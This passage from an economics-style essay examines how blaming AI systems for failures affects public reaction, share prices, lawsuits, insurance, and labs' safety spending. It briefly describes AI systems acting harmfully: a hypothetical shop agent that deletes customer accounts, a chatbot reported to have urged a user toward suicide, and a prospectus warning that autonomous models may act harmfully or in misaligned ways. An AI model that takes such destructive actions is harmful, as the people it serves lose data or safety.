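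A modern chatbot has nearly all of these features. It learned from data, it converses, it often has a name, and people ask it for advice on matters of judgement. Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest that a company that blames a chatbot should expect little leniency. But they tested the features one at a time, before ChatGPT existed, so we can only guess how people react to the combination. The evidence for the machine learning result is also stronger than the evidence for its explanation, because participants did not see Twitter's learning algorithm as significantly more human than its ordinary one.

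The differences are also modest, mostly between a quarter and half of the usual spread in people's answers. And participants generally recognized that people are behind algorithms. Those who read that computer algorithms had designed the Covid-19 advertisement still rated the error as largely human, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who read about managers.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. In *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis* (Malika and Maheswaran, 2026), 470 people read a press release that blamed a car defect on either an engineer or an algorithm. People who were more interested in other people than in objects judged the brand more harshly when the engineer was at fault, while those more interested in objects judged it more harshly when the algorithm was. If the engineers who buy coding agents are more interested in objects, as seems likely, then blaming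 a failure on the agent would be a poor excuse to give them.

### Paying for the wrong repair

A misleading explanation can do harm even if it doesn't change s, because a lab that misdiagnoses a failure may spend its money on the wrong repair. Suppose s stays at 0.7 and the lab spends the full $3 million on a problem that played little part in the failure, so the chance of another one falls only from 10 percent to 9. The public is hardly any safer, even though the lab's safety budget looks right.

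The invented online shop could easily make this mistake. If its managers accept that the agent "misread a request", they will probably pay for extra training on requests about old addresses. Then another customer asks to remove an old phone number, and the agent deletes that customer's account too. A confirmation step would have prevented both errors, but managers who blame a misreading are unlikely to consider one.

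Public opinion may encourage such mistakes. In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people about the Fiat Chrysler recall and the company's response, which was to increase supervision by either managers or technology. When an algorithm had caused the defect, participants rated the brand 4.71 if the company promised technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised human supervision. When employees had caused the defect, participants rated the brand higher if it promised human supervision (4.63 versus 4.15).

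Srinivasan and Abi concluded that after an algorithm makes an error, marketers should publicise technological supervision but not human supervision. Weingarden repeated the advice in *When Algorithms Go Bad*, the American Marketing Association's press release, but conceded that human supervision "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". A company can follow the advice and still hire human reviewers. But a manager who has to choose between the two kinds of supervision will get public credit only for the technological kind, which may be less useful.

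A company need not believe its own public explanation of a failure, as Amazon's new peer-review rule after the Kiro outage suggests. Wrong fixes are a greater danger when the people choosing the fix know only the public explanation, as customers and legislators often do.

A company can also cite an AI system's independence as a reason not to fix it. In its letter supporting AB 316, the Children's Advocacy Institute described a chatbot made by Glimpse AI that had urged a user to commit suicide. When the user complained, the company called moderating such talk "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts" and refused to act. This is a single case, reported by a group campaigning for the bill, but it comes closer than any experiment to showing a company using an AI's supposed autonomy to justify not spending money on a safeguard.

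### When "autonomous" raises the price

Calling a system autonomous could also increase s, because it alarms buyers. This gave Amazon a reason to insist that the Kiro outage was not an "AI autonomy issue".

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* makes the same argument to investors. It says a failure can do more damage now that models write code and take actions for their users, and predicts that the cost will reach the company as legal liability, tighter regulation, security spending, slower sales or lost trust among business customers. These are the channels that make up s, apart from staff and insurers, and on this account autonomy increases the cost that reaches the company through each of them.

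Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that autonomous AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The company also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could damage that work or the training of later models. Anthropic disclosed this autonomy as a financial risk to shareholders, whereas one might expect a lab that gained by presenting its models as independent agents to do so in its apologies.

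About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to mention every danger they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. A warning in a prospectus therefore shows only that lawyers considered a loss possible.

Customers can also leave a lab because it is too cautious. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nobody had accused Claude of failing. Anthropic warned in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A lab that weighs its customers' reactions therefore has to consider the business it could lose through caution as well as carelessness.

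Fear of autonomous AI is also a flawed incentive because it affects companies that did nothing wrong. If one lab's "rogue" agent leads to stricter rules for every lab, competitors that could not have prevented the failure bear part of the cost, and the lab that caused it bears correspondingly less.

### What share prices can and cannot reveal

If an AI failure is likely to lose a company customers and bring lawsuits and fines, its share price should fall when the news breaks. Economists measure this with an *event study*. They estimate how the shares would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and treat the difference between that and the actual movement over a few days as the effect of the event. This difference reflects investors' guesses about the company's future costs, so it is a rough measure of s × H.

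*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21.04 percent after AI incidents, but it studied only five firms. If one had lost 80 percent of its value for any reason and the other four had lost 6.3 percent each, the average would be the same. The paper also found a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow at firms with AI incidents, which may mean that struggling firms have more incidents.

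The estimated loss for the rest of the financial industry was 0.13 percent over three days. This is small, but it fits the idea that one company's failure hurts its competitors.

Research on cyberattacks, which has a longer history and much more data, gives a good reason for caution. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, searched newswire headlines for attacks on 119 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Over a three-day window, the companies' shares lost an average of 0.89 percent more than expected, a result that was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

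That calculation treats each attack as independent evidence and assumes that share prices are no more erratic than usual around an attack. But companies that suffer attacks tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together, and prices often swing more widely when there is news. Once Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically significant. They think many earlier studies, which left out these corrections, overstated their evidence.

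Some kinds of attack still seemed to reduce companies' value. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3 percent of their value, and attacks on healthcare companies cost 5.2 percent, while Celeny and colleagues found no significant effect for ransomware. Breaches of personal data, especially medical data, are also the most likely to bring lawsuits and fines. The model of care predicts this pattern, but customers' loss of trust could also produce it.

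Two of the earlier studies that Celeny and colleagues review concern budgets. Romanosky examined more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found that the average cost to the organisation was $6 million but the median was $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on computer security in a year. Firms may therefore spend modestly because a typical incident costs them little. Jensen and Paine studied American local governments hit by ransomware. Bond investors did not react immediately, but the governments spent more on information technology over the next two years. Evidently they did not need a market penalty to learn from an attack, perhaps because ransomware mostly harms its victim, which puts s close to 1.

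Neither Durongkadej and colleagues nor Celeny and colleagues compared failures that companies blamed on software with failures they blamed on people. Their results are evidence about whether incidents are expensive, but they don't show whether a company's explanation reduces the cost.

### What changed after families sued

Character.AI is one example of how companies respond to lawsuits over harm to minors. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company in Florida. Character.AI announced new protections for minors as the lawsuit became public. That December, days after two families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

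OpenAI also made changes after being sued. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide, and it acknowledged the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls at the end of September.

Both companies acted before any jury reached a verdict, which fits the model, in which a lab responds to the costs it expects. The sequence alone does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. Reporters, legislators and the FTC were asking about chatbots and children in the late summer of 2025, and Character.AI mentioned news reports and regulators' questions when it announced its ban. Some of the work may also have begun before the families sued.

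The changes differed considerably in how much the companies gave up. Character.AI gave up a group of users. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so they rely partly on families, and they do nothing for adults. A count of new safety features would not show this difference.

The pressure on OpenAI has since grown. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company that shared large passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August. Private plaintiffs filed five more cases that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families suing OpenAI, announced three new negligence cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Whether the law can hold the company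 responsible for such deaths is still an open question there (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

These cases are better evidence about the effects of liability than about the effects of describing failures as automated. In its November 2025 response to the parents' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. Character.AI relied on a free speech defense. Neither company mainly argued that the AI had acted alone, so we can't tell from their changes whether that argument would have let them do less.

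None of the experiments, share-price studies or lawsuits described here directly tests whether describing failures as automated reduces what labs spend on safety. That claim is an inference from evidence about how people react to failures and a theory of how firms respond to costs. A direct test would compare a lab's safety spending before and after several about equally harmful failures, some that the public blamed on the AI and others that it blamed on the company's decisions. Researchers would also need budgets that separated testing from ordinary product development.

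Researchers could also run a rougher test with executives at AI companies. They could give the executives the example of the $3 million tests, vary whether the press had described the industry's last failure as a rogue model or a skipped test, and ask how much they would spend. The executives would have no real money at stake, but they are at least the people who set real budgets.

### Who insures an AI failure

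Insurance can weaken or strengthen a lab's incentive to take care. If an insurer pays for every accident and charges all labs the same, a lab saves nothing by testing. If the insurer instead bases its price on risk and expects to cover 70 percent of the harm in the example, it would have to charge at least $7 million for the untested model and $2.8 million for the tested one. The $4.2 million difference is more than the tests cost, so the lab would run them. It would have this incentive before any accident happened, regardless of how it might describe one afterwards.

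Insurers have recently been moving towards a simpler policy, which is to refuse. Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage that they cause to others. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

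- one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation
- one excludes only personal and advertising injury
- one excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work

By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By midyear, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but doesn't show how many customers have policies that include one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed in July, thought the number would become clear only as businesses renewed their policies.

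Coverage has therefore mostly become uncertain rather than disappeared. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the ISO exclusion is optional and that other policies, such as those covering cyber risks or professional errors, may still pay for some AI losses. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue over coverage after a loss. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, the exclusions were spreading to policies for professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

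The ISO exclusions give companies a new reason to care how they describe a failure. They apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, so a business that publicly says its AI agent caused an injury gives its insurer an argument for refusing to pay. The business might keep its cover if it could blame an employee instead, but American courts often read "arising out of" broadly and might apply the exclusion if AI contributed at all. Some insurers go further. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved, so blaming an employee would hardly help.

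The labs have struggled to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for new AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* repeated the figure, but Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that it was disputed. Even if the figure is right, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was five times as large. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers did not have "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money or creating its own insurance company, and Anthropic was paying part of its settlement itself.

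A lab that pays its own claims has a stronger reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays regardless. However, it has no outside insurer with money at stake that could demand test results before agreeing to a price. Investors might take over that role, but they also profit from a quick release.

Self-insurance stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because a lab cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If a lab worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, s could not exceed 0.1, no matter how angry the public was or what people believed about the cause. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. He argued that when firms could not pay for the worst harm they might cause, the prospect of damages gives them too little reason to take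 care, which strengthens the case for setting safety rules in advance.
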